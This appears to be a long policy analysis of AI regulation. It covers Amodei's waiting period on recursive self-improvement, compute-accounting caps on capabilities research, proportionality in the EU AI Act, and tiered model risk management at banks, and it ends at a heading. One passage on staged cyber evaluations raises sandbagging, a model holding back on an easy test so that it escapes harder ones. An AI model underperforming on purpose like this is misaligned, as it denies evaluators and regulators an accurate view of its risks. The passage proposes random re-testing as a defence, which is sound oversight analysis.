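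Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that Anthropic's draft made a model much harder to block, and that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, was "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the bill's wording on which state laws it would override but, as Stanciuc reported it, did not promise to change the harm bar.

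By the end of November, Amodei, the company's chief executive, was asking for something broader. He wrote that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process. He also wanted a federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. "Unacceptable risk" could cover the model with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, but it is a much less predictable standard than a numerical threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure could avoid contested judgement calls, given how poorly anyone can assess these risks today.

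### Amodei's waiting period

The power to block models is part of the plan Amodei published on 30 November. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

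The speed limit, the most original part, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes a spectrum that starts with ordinary uses that have gone on for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without human understanding or intervention. He thinks AI cannot do the latter yet but may be able to soon.

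Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow.

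With a waiting period, regulators do not have to decide how much automated research is too much, and companies can plan around a fixed number of days, but regulators still need to know which models have to wait.

### How much stronger is "significantly greater"?

Amodei's wording does not specify what the new model should be compared with. Anthropic's own 14-day pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which could mean the company's frontier or the industry's. If it means the industry's, a company in second place could build a model far more capable than its last one and use it immediately, as long as the new model was still behind the leader's.

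The comparison also requires a unit of measurement. Saturated benchmarks cannot be used as one, experts disagree about how to calculate effective compute, and reviewers disagreed about Anthropic's figures for its own acceleration.

Even a perfect unit would leave a loophole. Suppose everyone accepted a single capability score, and a model had to wait if it scored at least 50% higher than the company's previous one. A company whose versions each improved by 20% would never have to wait, although after four versions its score would have roughly doubled:

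1.2^4 ≈ 2.07.

Regulators could compare each version with the last model that completed a wait. The third version would then have to wait, since 1.2^3 is about 1.73, but the company could use the first two in its research immediately.

Most of the published estimates of the wait's benefit are for a broader rule than the one Amodei described. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modelled a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, an assumption he called generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The table's first two rows give Lifland's median estimates, and the last gives Gould and Bostock's.

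| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that all progress stops during each 14-day wait and so calculated a longer delay. Six more generations of models would give 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he still considered hopelessly inadequate.

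These numbers are very uncertain, but exempting models that are only somewhat better would shorten the delays further. A simpler rule would apply the wait to every new model unless the developer shows that the update is trivial. This would sometimes delay small improvements needlessly, and researchers would lose a few weeks' use of them, but nobody would have to agree on what "significantly" means.

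A regulator that imposes a waiting period must still decide what a company may not do with its new model while it waits. Programmers might use the model to repair a customer-facing website, which seems harmless, or to repair the software that trains its successor. The regulator would need to tell these uses apart and find out which had taken place. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break the rule on computers that nobody monitors, and concludes that even a waiting period needs verified accounts of how a company uses its compute.

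### What counts as work on capabilities

If regulators need such accounts anyway, they could also limit the research directly. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Companies that exceeded a threshold would get incentives to move resources to other work, such as new applications of existing models. "Pacing" AI in this way is a popular idea, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" or how to do it.

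Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make one of the most careful attempts to supply the missing definition. They want to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI, and they set three tests for a definition of that work:

- Substantially restricting compute for the work should substantially slow AI progress.
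- This should remain true even if companies change or relabel their activities to escape the limit.
- Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

Westover and Sheffield note that one very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, passes all three tests. They reject it because a narrower definition lets companies use their remaining compute to make AI safer, and it lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would move towards the simple one by no longer exempting narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both.

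The proposal errs on the side of including harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress, on the grounds that the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy to draw exactly. It treats activities that need little compute as negligible. Broad coverage suits a limit that companies will be keen to avoid. If a researcher trains a model to write safer code and the model also becomes a better programmer, the company cannot avoid the limit by calling the project safety research.

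The burden would fall partly on safety research, which would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same restricted compute. There may be little safety research to begin with. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how companies allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate, which covers one week. If half of that 6% also improved capabilities, a cautious classification would leave only 3% of research compute clearly outside the limit.

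Ignoring activities that use little compute is riskier. A better algorithm may take little compute to find and save much more later. Presumably the company would have to test the algorithm at scale before relying on it, and that test would use enough compute to count.

### A ledger for compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its use of compute. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long, on which chips, and with what code or data. It would convert the time on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. An independent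 auditor would verify the result.

In one illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2% serves customers but also counts as capabilities research, because the company trains on the resulting data. Whether a customer conversation counts can therefore depend on whether the company later trains on it.

In a summary of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by about a year, much longer than the estimated delay from a 60-day wait. They add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

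The cap works only if the accounts are accurate. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their main worries include companies using computers outside the ledger and misclassifying research. They think additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under such pressure. A law would have to specify what its error tolerance was a percentage of. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%.

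Dean and Larsen also admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply. They argue that the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. That is a reasonable goal, but an auditor checking for such uses still needs to know what counts as an improvement in capabilities.

The cap also depends on the total. If a company's compute grows, 15% of it grows too. A company that now spends 66% on capabilities work would be back at the same absolute amount under the cap once its total had grown by a factor of

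66 / 15 = 4.4.

If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported, this would take about a year and a half. The cap would still keep research well below what the company could otherwise do, but not at a fixed level. A company could even raise its allowance by adding idle chips, if these counted towards the total, as they do in Dean and Larsen's illustration.

### California's proposed cap on self-improvement

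California's November review recommended a cap on self-improvement that would cover both developing and using recursive self-improvement. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input.

That description is hard to turn into a cap, because a model either can do this or cannot. It may also be easy to avoid, since a company could have an engineer approve the design and argue that this counted as human input. Amodei's spectrum suits a cap better because automation comes in degrees. The review also calls for more transparency about automated AI research, which could provide the necessary figures.

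Legislators would still have to define the quantity that a proportional limit applies to. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work made up about 12% of its research compute in the same July week, according to EconoTimes. A 10% cap on AI-driven research would have forced the company to cut back that week, but the same cap on models that design their successors without human input would not have required any cuts.

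## The duty to be proportionate in the EU AI Act

A cap on AI research works only if someone can measure the research. A proportionality clause avoids this problem by not setting a specific amount, which leaves companies and the regulator to work out how much is enough. The AI Act contains many such clauses, and the EU extended several of them in July 2026.

### A limit on legislators and a measure for companies

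In EU law, proportionality is first of all a limit on public authorities. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that an EU measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim and achieves it to at least a minimum degree, necessary if nothing less restrictive would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

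The town with the playground, for example, could ban dogs from all its streets. The ban would be suitable because it would keep dangerous dogs away from the children, but it would not be necessary if a fence worked just as well. If the only effective fence cost half the town's budget, the fence would be necessary but not balanced. Courts give regulators some discretion over these questions when the answers depend on complex technical evidence.

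Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. EU legislators introduced the ban in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and defend it as proportionate in the preamble. One reason they give is that a provider whose system was not meant for such images needs only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

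Legislators used proportionality to justify how far this ban goes, and a company that sells an image generator now has to use it to decide how many safeguards are enough. A court can check the legislators' reasoning once for everybody, but the company has to decide again for every product, and usually nobody outside the company sees its initial decision.

The check on legislators can be brief. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed most of the other amendments in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which covers proportionality in one sentence asserting that the changes do not go beyond what is necessary. The Commission prepared no impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing, though a separate staff document set out its reasons.

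EU laws differ in how much of the weighing they leave to companies. Dunn and De Gregorio, in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the 2021 draft of the Act with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Under the GDPR, each company assesses the risks of its own data processing and chooses the safeguards. The drafters of the AI Act instead assessed most of the risks themselves by sorting systems into categories. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models that leaves much of the weighing to companies, so the final Act is more mixed than the draft.

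### Where companies do the weighing

Even for high-risk systems, the Act's categories determine only which duties apply. The Act does not fix how much several of those duties require, and the code of practice for general-purpose models relies on proportionality even more.

| Provision | What the company adjusts | What it adjusts this to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 9 of the Act, on risk management | Measures that reduce risk | The remaining risk has to be acceptable |
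| Article 14, on human oversight | How closely people supervise the system | Its risks, its autonomy and the context |
| Article 17, on quality management | How it runs its internal procedures | The size of the organisation |
| Code of practice, on systemic risk | Depth of assessment, detail of documents and reports | The risk at each stage of the model's life |

Article 17 differs from the others because it ties proportionality to the provider's size. A small company can still build a dangerous system, so every provider, whatever its size, must keep the degree of rigour and the level of protection that the Act requires. A large company might have a compliance department approve every change to a system, while in a company of five, one engineer might record the change and another check it. Both would meet the requirement if they caught the same mistakes.

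The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of models with systemic risk to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it run light tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training, and look more closely if the results are worrying. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They are often expected to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

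Signatories also write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their voluntary safety policies. But a signatory has to justify its criteria and send the unredacted document containing them to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can then question lenient criteria before anything goes wrong.

The code also requires less of developers whose models are similar to ones already judged safe. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. They show this similarity using benchmark results and features such as architecture. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code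 of Practice* adds that developers do not have to publish summaries of the safety documents for such a model.

It makes sense not to repeat an expensive test for a minor update. But a developer usually has the information needed for this comparison only for its own models, so the exception mostly helps companies that already have a compliant model. A start-up with its first large model has nothing to compare it with, even if the model is less capable than everything the leading companies sell.

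### Relief for small and mid-sized companies

The Act already had lighter rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the Council of the EU describes as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A company that outgrew these limits lost the relief. The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, extend part of that relief to a new group called small mid-caps.

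The Act takes its definition of small mid-caps from a Commission recommendation of 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* (2026) gives the Commission's proposed limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. In February 2026 three parliamentary committees voted for higher limits in related bills, with fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in turnover.

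| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified form for technical documents | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Quality system explicitly scaled to size | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Simplified version of some parts of the quality system | Yes, if independent of other companies (previously only the smallest firms) | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, since July 2026, but not for prohibited practices |

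Many breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the lower figure now applies. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore falls from €15 million to €3 million.

It is harder to know how much work the other changes will save. Under the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider with a simplified quality system must still follow the rules on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and the 2026 amendments did not change that paragraph. The main high-risk duties start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission estimated that its whole package, which included many other changes, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

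The new group was supposed to keep duties from jumping suddenly as a company grows, but most of the relief still ends at a fixed size, though a higher one. Only Article 17 lets duties rise gradually. This is fairer to a company with 751 employees, but it also means the company cannot look up its exact duties.

The code of practice for general-purpose models says only that smaller companies should be able to comply in simplified ways "as proportionate", for example by being exempted from some reports. This probably affects few companies for now. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

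### How much testing is enough

The article by Mougan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, is the most developed attempt to turn proportionality into a method for AI. It grew out of workshops at the AI Office, and half of its 22 authors worked there or at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Although the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) states that the article does not represent the Commission's views, some of the people who will judge companies' tests helped to write it.

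The article applies the three legal requirements to evaluations, meaning tests that provide information about a model's risks. Let e stand for an evaluation's effectiveness, which is how much it tells the evaluators about the risk, and b for its burden. Then an evaluation is

- suitable if e ≥ e_min, the least information worth having;
- necessary if no other evaluation has e′ ≥ e and b′ < b;
- balanced if b is not clearly excessive for the information gained.

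To judge a test's effectiveness, evaluators should ask whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. A realistic test that every new model passes is still not sensitive. The burden of a test includes money, computing power and staff time, and also intrusions such as access to a model's confidential components or interruptions to a service customers use.

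Mougan and colleagues apply this to one danger, a malicious user using a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods.

| Method | What the model has to do | What the result shows | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after seeing the relevant lines of code | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
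| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to professional security work | How far the model gets and where it fails | Higher, because several systems must work together |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from a larger and more varied set | The most reliable picture of the three | Apparently the highest |

They suggest starting with the method that needs fewer resources. A model that clearly fails even when shown where to look is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the developer moves to a more demanding test and keeps testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

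This order is sensible, but in the example the necessity requirement rules out none of the three methods, because each can reach some level of effectiveness that the others cannot reach with less burden. The article also proposes measuring effectiveness along several dimensions. An evaluation that is better on even one dimension can then count as necessary despite a less burdensome alternative, so adding dimensions tends to leave more evaluations to choose from. That choice is made in the balancing step, which the article acknowledges requires a "normative judgment".

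Making this judgement therefore takes skilled people. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the 2026 amendments now require the EU to give the Office adequate resources. An understaffed regulator would probably accept whatever level of testing a company proposed.

Stopping after a model fails an easier test also assumes that the model tried, and companies already have trouble ruling out sandbagging. A model that held back on the first test would never have to take the harder tests. Evaluators could reduce this danger by giving the harder tests to a random sample of models that clearly failed the first, though this would burden some developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

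### One duty, two providers

The article says that burden should depend on a provider's size and capacity. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a large laboratory and a small provider each have to test a new model for the software danger. The laboratory has €10 billion in yearly revenue and the small provider €20 million. A run of the cheap test costs €20,000, the intermediate one €200,000 and the most demanding one €1 million. (All of these figures are hypothetical, because the article gives no costs.)

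The most demanding test would cost the laboratory 0.01% of its revenue and the small provider 5%, so the relative burden on the small provider would be 500 times as heavy.

The laboratory's previous model already solved nearly every task in the cheap test, so that test can no longer detect an improvement and is not suitable. The laboratory should use a harder one instead. Because the relative burden is so small, it has no good argument against the most demanding test.

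The small provider starts with the cheap test, which costs 0.1% of its revenue. If its model clearly fails, the provider can stop there. If the model succeeds, the provider has to pay another 1% for the intermediate test. If that result is unclear, the provider could argue that spending a further 5% on the demanding test is excessive. But Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing until the evaluators are confident, because EU law also contains a precautionary principle. The provider might propose a smaller version of the demanding test, or share the infrastructure with other developers, as the code encourages.

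The provider's release plans also matter. If it wants to publish the model's weights, the case for the full test is stronger because nobody can recall them afterwards. If it has promised customers a launch next week, it cannot count the resulting time pressure as part of the burden, because the article discounts self-imposed constraints.

So the small provider gets a cheaper starting point and a better argument at each step, but no exemption. Before testing, it knows only that its bill will be between €20,000 and €1.22 million. The laboratory can predict its own bill much more easily, and for a minor update it might also avoid outside evaluators by showing that the new model is similarly safe to its last one.

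### Whether the Act is really based on risk

Scaling duties within a category helps only if the category is right. Some legal scholars argue that the Act is not truly risk-based, mainly because legislators fixed a closed list of high-risk uses in advance instead of assessing each system. For example, recruitment is on the list, so the provider of software that removes duplicate applications from an employer's inbox has to rely on an exemption for narrow tasks and document why it applies. However, a health app that does not legally count as a medical device may have few duties even if its bad advice could injure someone.

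These critics raise the same objection to the rebuttable presumption that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. They also object that the Act gives too little weight to benefits. Under EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer can justify some risks by a device's benefits, so it could defend a diagnostic model that nobody fully understands by showing that the model is more accurate than a transparent one. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off.

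The critics also make a deeper objection based on fundamental rights. They argue that an act of discrimination is either lawful or unlawful, so a law should not treat it as a quantity that companies reduce to an acceptable level. This is a good reason not to let a company tolerate a little unlawful discrimination because preventing it is expensive. But courts often assess how seriously a measure interferes with a right before deciding whether the measure is lawful, so rights are more compatible with judgments of degree than the critics suggest.

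If Mahler is right that the tiers exist mainly to keep the law proportionate, a rough list may be good enough. But EU legislators conceded some of the criticism in the 2026 amendments. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording risked making systems high-risk without good reason. AI that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments also move AI in machinery largely under the machinery law, which reduces the overlap between the two laws.

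### Scenarios and a formula for weighing them

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues also complain that the Act's categories are too static, though they were writing about a draft. They propose assessing realistic scenarios with a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It divides risk into the danger itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and the available responses. For the recruitment software, the danger is that it deletes a genuine application. Exposure depends on how many people apply, vulnerability might be greater for applicants with common names, and the employer could respond by having someone check each deletion.

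Novelli and colleagues then add a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In a simple form, his Weight Formula compares two competing principles:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂).

I is how seriously a decision would interfere with a principle, A is the principle's general importance, and R is how reliable the evidence is. Alexy scores interference as 1, 2 or 4 and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. If W is above 1, the first principle prevails.

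Suppose fair treatment of applicants and the provider's freedom to do business are equally important, so that A₁ and A₂ cancel out. An assessor rates the threat to applicants as moderate (2) on uncertain evidence (½), and the burden of the high-risk duties as moderate (2) on solid evidence (1). Then W = (2 × ½) / (2 × 1) = ½, and the duties would be disproportionate. A second assessor who rates both the threat and the evidence for it one step higher, as serious (4) and solid (1), would get W = 4 / 2 = 2 and reach the opposite conclusion, that the duties are justified.

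The formula lets the two assessors see that they disagree about the threat and the evidence but not about the burden, though they cannot use it to determine who is right. Novelli and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their method to implement the Act, and that companies could use it to contest a high-risk classification or manage their own risks. It seems most useful for companies' own risk management, where a company needs to find its worst risks and can tolerate some imprecision.

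### Reasonableness and the risk that remains

Another reading of the Act focuses on what a provider must do once its system is high-risk. That depends on which kinds of misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, which safeguards are state of the art, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For instance, the developer of a diagnostic tool should expect that busy doctors will sometimes accept the tool's suggestions without checking them. The developer could design the tool to prevent this, or at least warn about it.

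This reading draws on the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Companies must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs €100,000 and would prevent expected harm worth €50,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the limit is €150,000 and the company must install the safeguard. The principle therefore favours safety, but a company cannot apply it exactly without knowing the multiple, and many harms to rights have no agreed price.

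These approaches differ in how well the provider of the recruitment software could predict its duties. With the Act's closed list, it can probably find out in an afternoon whether its software is high-risk, even if the list is too broad. With the scenario method, the answer might change when the provider wins a much larger customer, and it would depend on who did the scoring. The reasonableness approach does not determine whether the software is high-risk. It would guide the provider's thinking about safeguards but not establish when it had enough of them.

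Technical standards can make such duties more predictable by specifying which tests and procedures count as "appropriate". EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties largely because the standards were late, and they warned that companies would otherwise face much higher costs. Vague wording that looked flexible in the legislation had become a reason for delay. The best arrangement is probably a fixed list for deciding who has duties and a proportionality clause, backed by standards, for deciding how much they must do.

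### What "where appropriate" requires

A proportionality clause can also be so loose that nobody can break it. Suppose several AI companies sign a voluntary pledge to arrange outside testing "where appropriate", but the pledge doesn't define the phrase or name anyone to check how they apply it.

Like the pledge, the EU's code of practice is voluntary and lets some models go without outside testing. But a company that signs the code has to arrange the testing unless it can show that one of two exceptions applies, and the AI Office can ask for its reasons. A company that had signed only the pledge could decide that testing was not appropriate and skip it without having to explain why.

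## Tiers by risk and complexity in bank and insurance supervision

Bank and insurance supervisors also write clauses as loose as "where appropriate", but they can visit a firm and ask how it applied them. Banks use statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate potential losses, and a model that is wrong or misused can cost them a lot of money. Model risk management is the work of controlling this risk. A firm that does it well tracks nearly all its models but examines some much more closely than others.

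In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. How it applied depended on each bank's "size, nature, and complexity" and how much the bank used models. EU insurance law has a similar formula, "nature, scale and complexity". Neither formula includes a way to weigh a large, simple model against a small, complicated one, so firms have to decide for themselves.

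### Broad on purpose

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is unusually open about relying on proportionality instead of a definition. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) covers banks and insurers. When firms complained that the guideline's definition of a model was too broad, OSFI replied that it had left the definition "intentionally broad" and expected firms to manage each model according to its risk rating. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to DWW's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*. The 2025 version applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results".

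Those words alone would cover a spell checker. OSFI can accept this because a spell checker would get the lowest rating and need little further work. The bank still has to find and rate it, though, and firms asked for three years to prepare instead of twelve months. OSFI gave them until May 2027.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers just as broad a range of technology. Its *SS1/23* (2023) covers every model that informs business decisions, including models from outside vendors, but applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Whether logistic regression is AI, the question that delayed the European Commission's guidelines, hardly matters under either text, because a regression is a model and the bank has to rate it anyway.

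American supervisors have moved towards a narrower definition of a model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third agency replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method" or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank might also argue that a simple credit score isn't "complex" enough to count, but the agencies' other exclusions cover only things like spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules.

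The OCC (2026) partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, it replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which covers the same technologies as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners can't inspect a technology's promise, but including it in the definition does little harm, because the framework suggests classifying each use by its possible consequences, how much power to act the bank gives the system, and how closely people supervise it.

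The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk management in October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, including generative AI, at all financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

| Text | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US guidance, SR 26-2 | Complex quantitative models, but not generative AI or agents | Current since April 2026, not enforceable |
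| OCC examiner framework | Mainly generative AI and agents | Current since November 2026, no new duties for banks |
| UK, SS1/23 | All models that inform business decisions, at firms with approved internal models | Effective since May 2024, clarified in April 2026 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 (new version) | Any model that turns input data into results | Final, effective from May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | All forms of AI | Final, effective in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028 |

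### How a firm sorts its models

A firm starts with an inventory of its models, including any that came inside purchased software. It then scores each one for complexity and for materiality, which is roughly how much depends on the model.

In the US guidance, materiality combines a model's purpose with exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements usually counts as riskier than one that doesn't. Complexity is part of a model's "inherent risk", along with its assumptions and data quality. Singapore's consultation draft also had firms assess their reliance on a model, for example whether it makes mission-critical decisions, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

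A model's scores place it in a tier, which determines how closely the model is checked and controlled. Under the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, the rigour and frequency of validation should match the model's tier, and a firm with few or simple models can use much simpler criteria for its tiers. In validation, people with enough expertise and independence check the model's design and compare its predictions with what happened. Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use* explains that in Canada the rating will also determine how much documentation a model needs, how senior its approver must be, and what limits apply to its use.

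The US agencies accept that a bank may sometimes need a model before its validation is complete. The bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For a model a bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material.

### A credit score and a drafting assistant

Suppose a bank scores materiality (M) and complexity (C) from 1 to 5 and combines them using a weight w between 0 and 1:

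S = w × M + (1 − w) × C.

It sorts its models into three tiers. (These numbers are hypothetical, as supervisors leave such choices to firms.)

| Tier | Score | Validation | Average work per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 or more | 60 days, every year | 60 days |
| 2 | 2.5 to just under 3.5 | 20 days, every two years | 10 days |
| 3 | Under 2.5 | 3 days, every three years | 1 day |

The bank uses a credit score, calculated by a regression with eight inputs, to decide who gets $4 billion in consumer loans. The score's materiality is 5 and its complexity is 1. The bank also has a large language model assistant that drafts internal memos for employees to edit. The assistant's materiality is 2 and its complexity is 5.

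| Weight on materiality | Credit score | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w = 0.7 | 3.8, Tier 1 | 2.9, Tier 2 |
| w = 0.5 | 3.0, Tier 2 | 3.5, Tier 1 |

Changing the weight reverses the ranking of the two models. Validation of the credit score falls from 60 days a year to 10, although neither the model nor the loans have changed. The two models rank equally at w = 4/7, or about 0.57, so two sensible risk managers could easily choose weights on opposite sides of that value.

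In this case the higher weight on materiality seems better, because a mistake in the credit score affects billions of dollars in loans, while an employee will probably catch a mistake in a memo. The OCC similarly says in its framework that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The bank could also put every model with a materiality of 5 in Tier 1, whatever its complexity, so that the choice of weight could not move the credit score to a lower tier.

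Now suppose the bank lets the assistant change customers' credit limits without approval. Its materiality rises to 5, its score becomes 5 for any weight, and it moves to Tier 1. Nobody has retrained it, so its training compute is unchanged and a compute threshold would add no duties. But the new tier applies only if someone rates the assistant again. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when the use changes materially.

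### Missing models and uneven scores

There is little public evidence on how well firms do this. The most obvious problem is an incomplete inventory, since a model that isn't listed has no tier. UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23 what you don't know can hurt you*, a post from the British banking trade body, warned of potentially thousands of models across a bank, some inside vendors' products for tasks such as fraud prevention. A language-model assistant could also arrive in an update to software the bank already uses. Even when the bank knows about a vendor's model, the vendor may not share its code, data or methods, so the complexity score is partly a guess.

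Scores probably also differ between firms. According to Forvis Mazars' *Model risk management*, the PRA suggests measures of materiality such as exposure size and book value. But the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the policy statement that accompanied SS1/23, let firms choose which factors determine complexity. The US agencies point out that similar models can present different risks at different banks, so different scores aren't necessarily mistakes, and real inconsistency is hard to spot. A supervisor could test for it by asking ten banks to score the same five imaginary models.

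Scoring models one at a time can also hide a shared weakness. If twenty low-tier assistants all run on one company's language model, a single fault could affect all of them at once. In the April guidance, the US agencies describe assessing risk in aggregate as well as individually, including the risk from common data or methods, as sound practice. The OCC's November framework is worded to avoid implying that banks must add up their AI risk, though interdependencies are among the factors a bank may consider.

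### When expectations harden

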